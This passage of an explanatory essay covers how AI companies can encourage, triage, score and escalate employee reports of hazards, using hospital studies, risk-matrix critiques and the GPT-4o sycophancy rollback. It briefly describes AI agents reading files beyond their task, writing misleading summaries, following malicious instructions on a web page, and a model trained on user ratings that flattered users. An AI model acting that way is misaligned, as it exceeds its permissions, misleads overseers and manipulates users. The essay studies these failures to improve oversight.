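Some people also like being the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put students in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member $10. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this member would get nearly as much. Only the first volunteer had to pay, which let the researchers identify students who wanted to be first. They made up 22 per cent of students when helping cost $1 and 15 per cent when it cost $4. When the researchers promised to name the person who paid, the shares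 were 36 and 19 per cent.

If 15 per cent of employees are like this, a group of ten witnesses has an 80 per cent chance of including at least one. At 36 per cent, the chance is almost 99 per cent. Thanking people publicly might therefore be an easy way to get more reports, at least from those who don't need anonymity. Bergstrom and colleagues add that such volunteers are enough only for tasks that don't need many people. A few of them could alert a company to one faulty permission, but finding out how often agents open files they don't need takes reports from many teams.

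Evidence from real emergencies is also encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in the UK, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of intervention by about 10 per cent. But people in the street can see the fight and whether anyone is stepping in. An engineer reading a log is more like a student alone with an intercom, who can see neither the emergency nor how others are responding.

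She may also misjudge how many others have seen the problem. Suppose forty engineers use the same agent, and she assumes they have all seen the stray file reads. If the downside of reporting is a fifth of the benefit, the formula gives her only a 4 per cent chance of reporting. If the others never opened their logs, there is a 96 per cent chance that the company gets no report. Experiments in which everybody knows about the problem can't rule this out, and it seems likely in a company where agents produce far more logs than people read. A simple remedy is to tell staff to assume nobody else has noticed.

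### Harm that hospital staff didn't think to report

Investigators can directly measure how much harm goes unreported in hospitals by finding cases in patients' medical records and checking whether staff reported them. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). It took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers found 302 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient. The investigators then asked the hospitals which of these cases were in their incident reporting systems and received answers about 293.

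Hospital staff had reported 40 of the events, or 14 per cent. Severity made little difference, as staff had reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. Every hospital had a reporting system, and the administrators interviewed said they relied heavily on it.

According to the administrators, staff probably hadn't seen most of the missed events as reportable, and these made up 62 per cent of all events in the sample. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported, and the administrators suspected that people had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them. Free-riding of the sort Diekmann described can therefore explain only some of this smaller group. If staff had reported every event in it, the share of harmful events reported would have risen from 14 to only 38 per cent.

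Several of the reasons for not recognising an event have obvious equivalents in an AI company:

- Nobody had made a perceptible error. The engineer's agent had done its job, and no colleague had broken a rule.
- The harm was an expected side effect. Staff may similarly regard false statements or stray file reads as just what models do.
- It happened all the time. Staff had reported only one of 17 events related to catheters, a common source of harm.
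- The patient had suffered little harm, or somebody had already put it right. An engineer who quietly narrows the agent's permissions herself may feel that there is nothing left to report.

Administrators gave these explanations about two years after the events, so they are partly guesses about what nurses and doctors were thinking. The low reporting rate is more reliable, although hospitals may have failed to find or hand over some reports.

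Training seems to help with the kinds of events it covers. Staff had reported all the patient falls in the sample, and hospitals often make falls a focus of their safety work. HHS OIG recommended a list of potentially reportable events to teach staff what to look for. An AI company could write a similar list that includes stray file access and misleading agent summaries. The company would have to say that the list was incomplete, because one reason the administrators gave for missed reports was that the event wasn't on the hospital's mandatory list.

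The inspector general's office repeated the exercise with patients who had left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals had missed 49 per cent of the events, and investigators couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. This large apparent improvement doesn't show that staff had become much better at reporting, because the new figures also count events that hospitals found by other means. Reviews of medical records flagged 54 per cent of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 per cent.

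Staff still missed events mainly because they didn't recognise them as harm. They hadn't considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm. Becker's Hospital Review notes in *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* that another 20 per cent were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying illness, and that hospital staff said only 8 per cent were events they should have captured.

### How managers affect reporting

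The best-known evidence that people report more when they trust their manager also comes from hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. Edmondson expected better-led units to make fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

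The rate of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the better-led units had higher rates. The correlation between a unit's error rate and how well its nurse manager coached staff was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the units ranked in exactly the same order on both. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors and did not necessarily make more.

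Her best evidence for this comes from separating the errors by how the investigators found them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only from staff reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in the charts. If better-led units had really made more mistakes, the charts should have shown a similar pattern. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception.

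Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors anyone detected. A direct measure of willingness to report correlated more weakly with the error rate, at 0.55, which was not significant by the study's standard. The results still give AI companies good reason not to reward teams for having few reports, because the members of a team with none may be very careful or may be afraid of their manager.

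In one of the stricter units, a nurse who had made a mistake told the researchers that she was "made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. Managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson told the magazine that how openly staff discussed mistakes depended on the small work group and not on the culture of the whole organisation, since units in the same hospital could differ sharply.

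Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken emphasise the organisation more. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), they argue that silence often begins with senior managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to centralise decisions and give employees few ways to pass information upwards. Employees compare experiences and come to share the view that speaking up is futile or dangerous. A new engineer could adopt this view from her colleagues without filing a report herself.

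The paper is theoretical, so it offers an explanation to test but doesn't measure how common such silence is. It also helps explain where people get their estimates of the cost c and the benefit b, which the volunteer's dilemma leaves out. If everybody learns from the same few stories, everybody may overestimate the cost, and even the occasional person who always volunteers may give up. Edmondson's results suggest that those stories can differ between teams. A company that surveys its staff about speaking up should therefore look at the answers team by team, since a good average can hide a team in which nobody dares to report.

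### What AI employees say about awareness and trust

The evidence from AI companies is much more limited. It consists mostly of interviews, and nobody has compared employee reports with an independent count of hazards, as the inspector general's office did for hospitals.

Alessia Vlasceanu of the University of Manchester interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. They readily named problems with the systems they built, including inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, according to the university's announcement, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. They blamed deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed, and Vlasceanu said that raising concerns hurt them professionally.

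In the hospital studies, by contrast, the main problem was that staff didn't recognise what they had seen. The difference may be because an interviewer who asks engineers about ethical risks has already told them what to look for. During normal work, the same engineers might overlook a stray file read. A company can have both problems, and they need different remedies, because training won't help someone who expects a report to damage her career.

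The AI Whistleblower Initiative has spoken to current and former employees of frontier AI companies. It reported in 2025 that many didn't know about, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt poorly informed about the procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing.

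People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation are probably more worried than their colleagues, so these interviews can't show how common such views are. The interviews were also about formal channels for raising concerns, and staff may feel more relaxed about logging a routine hazard. But the first employee's discomfort is a serious problem for any company designing a reporting system. If even asking how to report looks suspicious, the company has to tell everyone the procedure without waiting to be asked.

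Publishing the policy is one way to do that, and it lets people look it up without leaving a trace on the company's network. When the initiative began campaigning for publication in 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies it was tracking that had published its policy. Late that year, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to follow. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the initiative described the new version as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Publishing a policy can make employees aware of it fairly quickly, but trust will probably take longer because they will want to see what happens to the first few people who use it.

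Better data may come from an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, which AIWI is running with Coventry University. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they use. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

The survey has to protect respondents' identities while confirming that they work at these companies. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI plans to screen out impostors by asking questions only insiders could answer and looking for inconsistent responses. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, but elsewhere on the same page it promises to collect no metadata. It may mean only that it keeps nothing that could identify anyone. Even so, the employees with the most to say about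 mistrust are the most likely to notice the discrepancy and decide not to take the survey.

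## How a report is logged, scored and given an owner

The company could easily handle the engineer's report of the stray file reads if it were the only one. A thousand reports are much harder to handle because most are minor, a few may be serious, and nobody has time to read them all closely.

AI companies have published little about how they log employee reports, score them and assign them owners. NVIDIA has published a scoring formula, but most of the evidence on the other steps comes from hospitals and software bug trackers.

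### The report form

A good form asks for what the reporter knows and the company couldn't easily find out later. The engineer might fill it in like this:

| Field | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What happened | While fixing a failing test, the agent opened files in another team's folder, including one with database passwords |
| When, and during what task | Tuesday at 10:40, test repair in the billing code |
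| System | Name of the agent, model version, permissions at the time |
| Evidence | Link to the agent's log |
| Harm so far | None that I know of |
| Worst that could plausibly have happened | The agent could have copied a password somewhere public |
| Could it happen again today? | Yes, the permissions are the same |
| Contact | By name, in confidence or anonymously |

An employee who reports an AI agent's misbehaviour needs to give the model version because the next update may change the agent's behaviour. If the incident involves a password file, she should link to it instead of pasting its contents, since many people may read the report. The company can reuse some of these details in its regular risk reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these reports cover observed misbehaviour and internal models' permissions.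 California's SB 53 requires developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

The form should not have a severity rating already filled in. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) examined 361,006 bug reports from Eclipse, an open-source software project. Two thirds were rated "normal", the default, which many reporters never change. An open question about the worst plausible outcome at least makes the reporter think about how serious the problem could be.

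Many reports will still have gaps. In hospitals, the first report of an event is often incomplete and safety staff have to look up the missing facts, according to *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026). A company could make every field compulsory, but a longer form takes more effort to fill in, and some people would give up. It is better to accept incomplete reports and have someone ask follow-up questions. Anonymous reporters need a way to answer them, such as a private code that opens a message thread.

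### Receipts and duplicates

The engineer should get a receipt and a reference number immediately, and the name of the person handling her report within a day or two. The system sends the receipt whether or not anyone has opened the report, so a company should measure its response time by how long it takes for a person to read the report.

That person then checks whether anyone else has reported the same thing. Linking duplicates to one entry, rather than deleting them, preserves the count. If six engineers report stray reads by the same agent in one month, deleting five of the reports makes a regular problem look like a single odd event. Even six is probably too low, because staff in the 2012 hospital study had reported only 14 per cent of harmful events. At that rate, six reports would represent more than 40 cases.

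Linking reports can also hide a problem. Two agents might open the same password file, one because it had overly broad permissions and the other because it followed malicious instructions on a web page. If the company closes the second report as a duplicate, it may fix the permissions and never look for the instructions.

Duplicate reports also show how unreliable severity ratings are. Kanatov and colleagues cite earlier research on Eclipse, Mozilla and OpenOffice in which about half of the duplicate reports had different severity ratings, although they described the same problem. A cautious company would give linked reports the highest of their ratings until someone has checked why they differ.

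### Triage, thresholds and backlogs

Triage staff first check whether harm could occur before anyone looks at the report again. In the engineer's case it could, because the agent still has access to the folder, but somebody can block that access in a few minutes and investigate later. Staff also consider whether the evidence supports the account, though they should be slow to reject a vague report, since the reporter may have seen only part of the problem. They then send the report to security, model safety, legal or another team, depending on its subject.

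Suppose a company gets 1,000 reports a month, of which 10 are serious. Triage catches 90 per cent of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. It therefore flags about 58 reports, 9 of them serious, and misses one serious report among the roughly 940 it sets aside.

Triage has sorted 95 per cent of all reports correctly, yet only about 15 per cent of the flagged reports are serious. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when serious reports are this rare, because a company that flagged no reports would still sort 99 per cent of them correctly.

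The company can change the balance by moving the threshold for flagging a report. The table gives two invented alternatives, based on an assumed review time of half an hour per flagged report.

| Threshold | Serious reports caught | Other reports flagged | Total flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 of 10 | 1% | 17 | 8 hours |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 5% | 58 | 29 hours |
| Loose | 10 of 10 | 20% | 208 | 104 hours |

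Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one takes 75 more hours a month and catches one more serious report. That would be well worth the time if the report concerned a model that helps people make weapons, but perhaps not if the worst outcome were a few hours of lost work. A company can set different thresholds for different subjects.

A company also needs enough reviewers to handle the reports its threshold flags. If they can handle 50 flagged reports a month and 58 arrive, the backlog grows to about 100 in a year and a new report waits two months. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few employee reports will describe such an incident, but the company can't tell which ones do until someone reads them. A manager under pressure could shorten the queue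 by raising the threshold, but then more of the serious reports would go unread.

Reviewers see false alarms and can easily count them, but missed reports are much harder to find. In the example, reading 100 randomly chosen reports from the 940 set aside would give the company only an 11 per cent chance of finding the serious one. It could learn more by adding some invented serious reports to the queue and counting how many of them the triage step flags. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, and someone has to remove the invented reports before they reach the risk register.

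### Using AI for triage

A language model could read all 1,000 reports within minutes. Han and colleagues tested how well models would classify hospital events. They generated 5,074 fictional accounts of events and asked 15 models whether Minnesota requires hospitals to report each event. The models could request missing facts from a simulated patient record or answer that the rules left the case uncertain. Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases and agreed with the intended answer in 87.

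Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict in 95.3 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 94.6 per cent. They were worse at recognising when a case was uncertain and a human should decide. GPT-5.5 did best at this, with an F1 score of 79.7 out of 100. F1 falls if a model misses uncertain cases or calls clear ones uncertain. The older GPT-5 scored 12.8, although 90 per cent of its verdicts were right.

Newer models will probably do better, but uncertain cases are likely to be common in employee reports. The stray file reads are a good example, because nobody had written a rule against them. A model that always gives a definite answer might well classify that report as harmless. Minnesota also has a detailed official list of reportable events, and most AI companies would have to write their own.

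Some companies may prefer a small model that they can run on their own machines, so that confidential reports stay inside the company. Kanatov and colleagues trained two such models to rate Eclipse bug reports. Llama 3 8B found only 36 per cent of the critical ones, and Qwen 2.5 7B found 69 per cent. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do.

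The same project shows why a company should check how a triage tool was tested. It began as a master's thesis that overstated the models' scores because a faulty routine had added invented correct answers, one for every four real ones. The researchers found the problem and recalculated everything.

A company should also compare tools by how many serious reports they miss. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini caught 98.4 per cent of the urgent inquiries, more than any other model tested, although it did not have the best overall score. Such a model may be the better choice for triage.

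Human ratings are an unreliable standard for judging these tools. On a carefully selected set of reports, the models in *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) detected severe incidents in cancer radiotherapy about as well as people did. But hospitals use different severity scales, so two hospitals could score the same report differently, and earlier research found that people's ratings varied with their profession. A model trained on past ratings will probably learn these biases.

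An AI company may triage reports with the same model that a report is about, and that model could fail to flag behaviour it would show itself. The attached log may also contain text that the model treats as instructions. A sensible precaution is to let the model raise a report's urgency but require a human to lower it or close the report. The model's mistakes would then mostly waste reviewers' time.

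### Scoring a risk with NVIDIA's formula

After triage, someone scores the risk. Simkin and colleagues describe NVIDIA's method, which starts from the company's repository of potential hazards, where each hazard is linked to the assets it concerns. The method works best when a model's capabilities and use are known. For frontier models, NVIDIA adds stress tests to look for risks that may or may not exist.

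The team then scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

or, in full,

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
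| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

"Observability" is a confusing name, because a higher value means that the hazard is harder to observe.

The stray file reads might have medium frequency (3). They are intermittent (1) and instantaneous (2), and they are also hard to detect (1) and random (2). The score is 3 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 27.

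If the company adds alerts that make stray reads easy to detect, detectability falls from 1 to 0.5 and the score to 3 × 3 × 2.5 = 22.5. If it instead narrows the agent's permissions so that stray reads become very rare, the score falls to 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Preventing the reads lowers the score more than detecting them does, which is sensible.

Its measure of severity is much less convincing because it counts how long a hazard lasts and how fast it begins, but not how many people it harms or how badly. The engineer's hazard scores 27 whether the folder holds the password to a test account or to a million customers' records.

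Two very different hazards can also get the same score. Suppose a model puts a company's logo in the wrong colour on every page it produces. The error is frequent, permanent and instantaneous, but easy to detect and localised, so it scores 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. A very unlikely leak of the whole customer database, caused by a random hidden fault, scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16.

Simkin and colleagues say that the exact numbers provide little insight and that comparing risks is far more valuable. But the missing information matters most in comparisons. NVIDIA's risk level for each model reflects the stakes, since a healthcare model ranks above a retail one, but it doesn't help a team compare two hazards in the same model. The simplest improvement would be to record the number of people at risk and the worst plausible harm next to the score.

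NVIDIA's example template for recording a risk analysis gives disinformation a score of 49, which the formula can't produce because its two highest possible scores are 64 and 48. The template's score after controls, 5, is possible, but if the original score was meant to be 48, the listed controls could reduce it to 5 only by cutting the frequency from high to very low. The numbers may be placeholders, but a company that uses such a formula should let software calculate the total from the ratings.

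NVIDIA's document applies from August 2025 and appears to be the current version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that lists updates for several other companies but none for NVIDIA. The index may be out of date, though, because it still lists xAI's framework under an older title.

A score is useful only if people know what to do about it. NVIDIA sets no hazard score at which a team must act, so it isn't clear what to do about a score of 27. This weakness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 developers below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

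### The case against risk matrices

Most organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) rates both from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5 per cent, 3 means 20 to 50 per cent, and 5 means above 80 per cent. An impact of 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic. NVIDIA's formula has more parts but also turns categories into numbers and multiplies them, so it has some of the same problems.

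The best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. Such a matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. On the UK government's scale, a catastrophe scores 5 whether its probability is 4 per cent or one in a million. A 30 per cent chance of harm with an impact of 2 scores 6, so it ranks above both.

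According to Cox, matrices can be "worse than useless" when the likelier risks tend to be less severe. For example, suppose a company uses a grid with only two levels, where likelihood is high above 50 per cent and severity is high above 50 points out of 100. A risk is medium if one of them is high, and low if neither is.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
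| A | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
| B | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| C | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

The company would deal with A and C first, although B is the largest risk. In all three, the likelihood in per cent and the severity add up to 75. If that were true of all the company's risks, every risk it rated medium would be smaller than every risk it rated low, and choosing at random would give better results. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common, because many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones. Employee reports in an AI company probably show the same mix.

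Cox also found that the ratings depend on judgement, so two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the categories with numerical ranges and probability distributions. For the engineer's agent, the company could start with its logs. Suppose they show 50 stray reads a week, or 2,600 a year. If one in 10,000 leads to a leaked password, the company should expect a leak about every four years. But the one in 10,000 is a guess. If the true figure is anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, the company should expect between 2.6 leaks a year and one every 38 years. Unlike a score of 27, this range shows how uncertain the estimate is. It also shows what the company needs to find out, but nobody could do this for 1,000 reports a month.

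Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, defends the matrices, arguing that critics study badly designed ones in isolation, while competent users combine them with other evidence and decide how to spend money in a separate step. He also says that rare disasters and frequent nuisances are hard to compare with any tool. The article promotes risk assessment software, but these are reasonable points. Talbot agrees with the critics that multiplying likelihood by impact is a mistake, though the UK government's toolkit, published three years later, still uses that method.

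Better labels can make matrices easier to use. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the risk by a fixed amount, because they more clearly separate small risks from very large ones. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea on 1,273 people in the UK. Each step on the scale meant a fivefold increase, but some participants saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Participants who saw the fivefold labels correctly answered an average of 10.4 of 18 questions comparing risks, against 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. In a separate experiment, people did no better on these questions with a standard matrix than with a short paragraph of text. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary floods, so trained risk staff might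 do better.

Better labels still leave ratings subjective, and *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part II* (2024), a review of the mathematics, concluded that the evidence suggests matrices are unreliable. They are still useful for deciding what to look at first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for quickly gauging the significance of a new safety concern, for example after an incident. A company needs something similar when an employee report arrives. Using the score to decide whether to release a model would be much riskier. A person should also read any report whose worst plausible outcome is catastrophic, however low its score.

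### The register entry and its owner

If the report describes a risk that the company hasn't recorded, someone adds it to the risk register. If the risk is already there, they link the report to the existing entry and check whether the score is still right. The engineer's report might lead to this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An agent exposes customer passwords that it found outside its task |
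| Hazard | Agents can read other teams' folders |
| Linked reports | Six, from three teams |
| Score | 27 now, 9 expected after treatment |
| People at risk | All customers in the billing database |
| Treatment | Block the password folder today; limit each agent to the folders its task needs |
| Owner | Head of agent tools, by name |
| Deadline | Today for the block, 30 days for the new permissions |
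| Status | Open; block in place |
| Review | After any change to the model or its tools |

NVIDIA's risk analysis template has columns for the asset, hazard, controls and remaining risk, but none for an owner, deadline or status, which NVIDIA may track elsewhere. The UK government lets teams use their existing registers as long as people can see and update each risk, its owner and the measures taken against it. It also encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it, which would help them notice when several teams have the same problem.

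A register can become too long to use. Talbot says lists of several hundred risks usually shrink to 30 to 50 once someone combines the related ones. But if the company merges the engineer's hazard into an entry called "misuse of data by AI", people may forget that agents can still open the password folder. Linking the entry to the original reports reduces that danger.

Naming one person as owner, instead of a team, avoids another volunteer's dilemma. That person needs the authority and budget to fix the problem. If the score is high enough to justify halting the agent, someone more senior may have to decide. When an owner leaves or changes jobs, the system should immediately send a request for a replacement, or the entry may go unattended for months.

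The owner has four basic options, according to the UK government. The company can avoid the risk, for example by not using agents on that code. It can also limit the risk with narrower permissions, transfer some of it to another company better placed to manage it, or accept it. Accepting a risk can be reasonable, but the owner should record the reason and a date to review it, so that anyone reading the register later can see that the risk wasn't forgotten.

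Separate deadlines for the quick fix and the permanent one make it harder for the quick fix to become the only one. Blocking one folder, for example, makes the engineer's report seem less urgent, even though the agent can still open all the others. An owner who needs more time should have to ask for it and give a reason, because a deadline that people can move without explanation has little effect.

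### Closing the report

An owner can easily close a report too early, such as when someone has only promised a fix or assigned the work to an engineer. The company should keep the report on the stray file reads open until the new permissions are in place and someone has checked a few weeks of logs. It may have to reopen the report later. Simkin and colleagues say that NVIDIA repeats its risk assessments when a component changes significantly, when operating conditions change, or when a hazard is severe or occurs often.

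Many reports end without a fix. In a sample of 20,000 Eclipse bug reports studied by Kanatov and colleagues, developers marked 64 per cent as fixed. They closed 13 per cent as duplicates, 8 per cent because the software worked for them, 7 per cent as invalid and 6 per cent because they did not intend to fix the problem. These can all be good decisions, but a reporter who sees only the word "closed" may conclude that nobody took the report seriously, which could make them less likely to report again.

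The company's answer to the engineer could be short: "We have blocked the password folder and will limit all agents to their task folders by the 30th. We found no sign that the agent copied anything." If the company decides to change nothing, she needs a fuller explanation, since she may know something the owner has missed. She should be able to reply directly to the message, and a reply with new evidence should reopen her report.

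## How a report reaches someone who can act

The head of agent tools blocked the password folder on the day of the engineer's report and promised new permissions within 30 days. On day 31, the agents can still open every other folder because the team has postponed the work to avoid slowing the agents down. The report now has to go to someone who can overrule the head of agent tools or give the team enough people to do the job.

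Escalation will often fail if it depends on the engineer's persistence, since she has her own work to do and may not know who has the authority to act. A company can instead decide in advance which events require escalating a report, how quickly and to whom.

### Escalation rules

A workable set of rules could fit in a short table. The times here are only examples.

| Trigger | Who gets the report | Time to respond |
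|---|---|---|
| Harm could happen today | The safety or security lead on call | 1 hour |
| The risk owner misses a deadline or disputes the risk | The owner's manager and the risk team | 5 working days |
| The reporter's manager or the risk owner is part of the problem | The chief risk officer | 2 working days |
| An executive rejects the risk team's advice, or the report is about an executive | A named member of the board | Before the disputed work goes ahead |

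The best triggers require little judgement. For example, software can detect a missed deadline and escalate the report automatically. A rule to "escalate serious concerns" leaves the decision to the risk owner, who may have good reasons to hope the concern isn't serious.

Time limits matter because a manager can reject a report by never answering it, which is easier than refusing in writing. Under these rules, a report that isn't answered in time goes to the next level. But a report that spends five working days at each of three levels takes three weeks to reach the top, which is too slow if the model launches that week. The limits should therefore get shorter as the launch approaches.

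An employee also needs a way to report a problem without going through her line manager, who may have set the deadline that caused it. She should be able to do this without explaining why. If she first has to show that her manager is at fault, a routine report about folder permissions becomes an accusation, and she may well decide not to make it.

The board should see very few reports, mainly those about executives and those where executives have overruled the risk team. Boards meet only a few times a year, so one director has to take reports between meetings. Whoever ends up with a report should have to fix the problem, stop the work, or accept the risk in writing.

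### Toyota's cord

Stopping the work is the most drastic of these options, and the usual model for it is the cord on Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, which turns on a light and calls the team leader. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that workstation.

The worker can pull the cord without having to prove anything, and someone with more authority comes at once. If they can't agree on a fix in time, the line stops. In most offices, by contrast, a product launches on schedule unless somebody senior steps in.

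Some AI work is easy to stop in this way. The engineer can halt her own agent and lose almost nothing, and a company can usually resume a paused training run from a saved copy of the model. A launch is harder to stop because a suspected problem can take much longer to check. A team leader can often see within a minute whether a car door fits, but finding out whether a new model is too eager to please its users might take weeks, and few companies would let one employee hold up a launch for that long.

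### Who decides at AI developers

Published safety frameworks give employees only a partial idea of who could stop something. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, so its score may not reflect the officer's current powers.

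OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and its board has a Safety and Security Committee. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Both bodies still had a role in October 2026, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers addressed both bodies as holding "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI" and asked the company to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

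G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of senior staff. It is not the company's board of directors, so an employee with a complaint about top management would still need another way to report it.

These bodies mostly deal with severe risks from the most capable models. They might hear about an agent that steals passwords, but they are unlikely to hear about an overdue permissions fix unless someone escalates it under the company's ordinary rules.

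### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

Companies rarely publicize escalations that worked. The three cases below became public because harm followed or because an employee went outside the company. They can show how an escalation goes wrong, but not how often. A company that quietly fixed 97 of 100 escalated problems could look the same from outside as one that fixed none of its three.

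On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week later.

In-house experts had talked to the model before the launch, as they did with every new version. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

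The evidence against the testers' comments looked strong. The model had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of its behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' comments, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It didn't name the people who made this decision.

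Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later thought had probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B tests also counted these ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. The testers' impressions were one of the few checks that didn't depend on user approval.

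By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company described the launch as "the wrong call".

The testers' doubts reached people who could have stopped the launch, but those people had no rule for weighing the doubts against good metrics. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It did not say how many testers would need to have doubts before it acted, or who would decide.

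OpenAI may have had reason to discount its testers' doubts. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it gave no figures on how often testers had doubts about versions that turned out fine. If such false alarms were common, "slightly off" was a weak warning. A more useful rule might give a tester with such a feeling another day to look for examples. Several conversations in which the model praised a terrible idea would have been much stronger evidence.

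### The account OpenAI didn't report to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in British Columbia who had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

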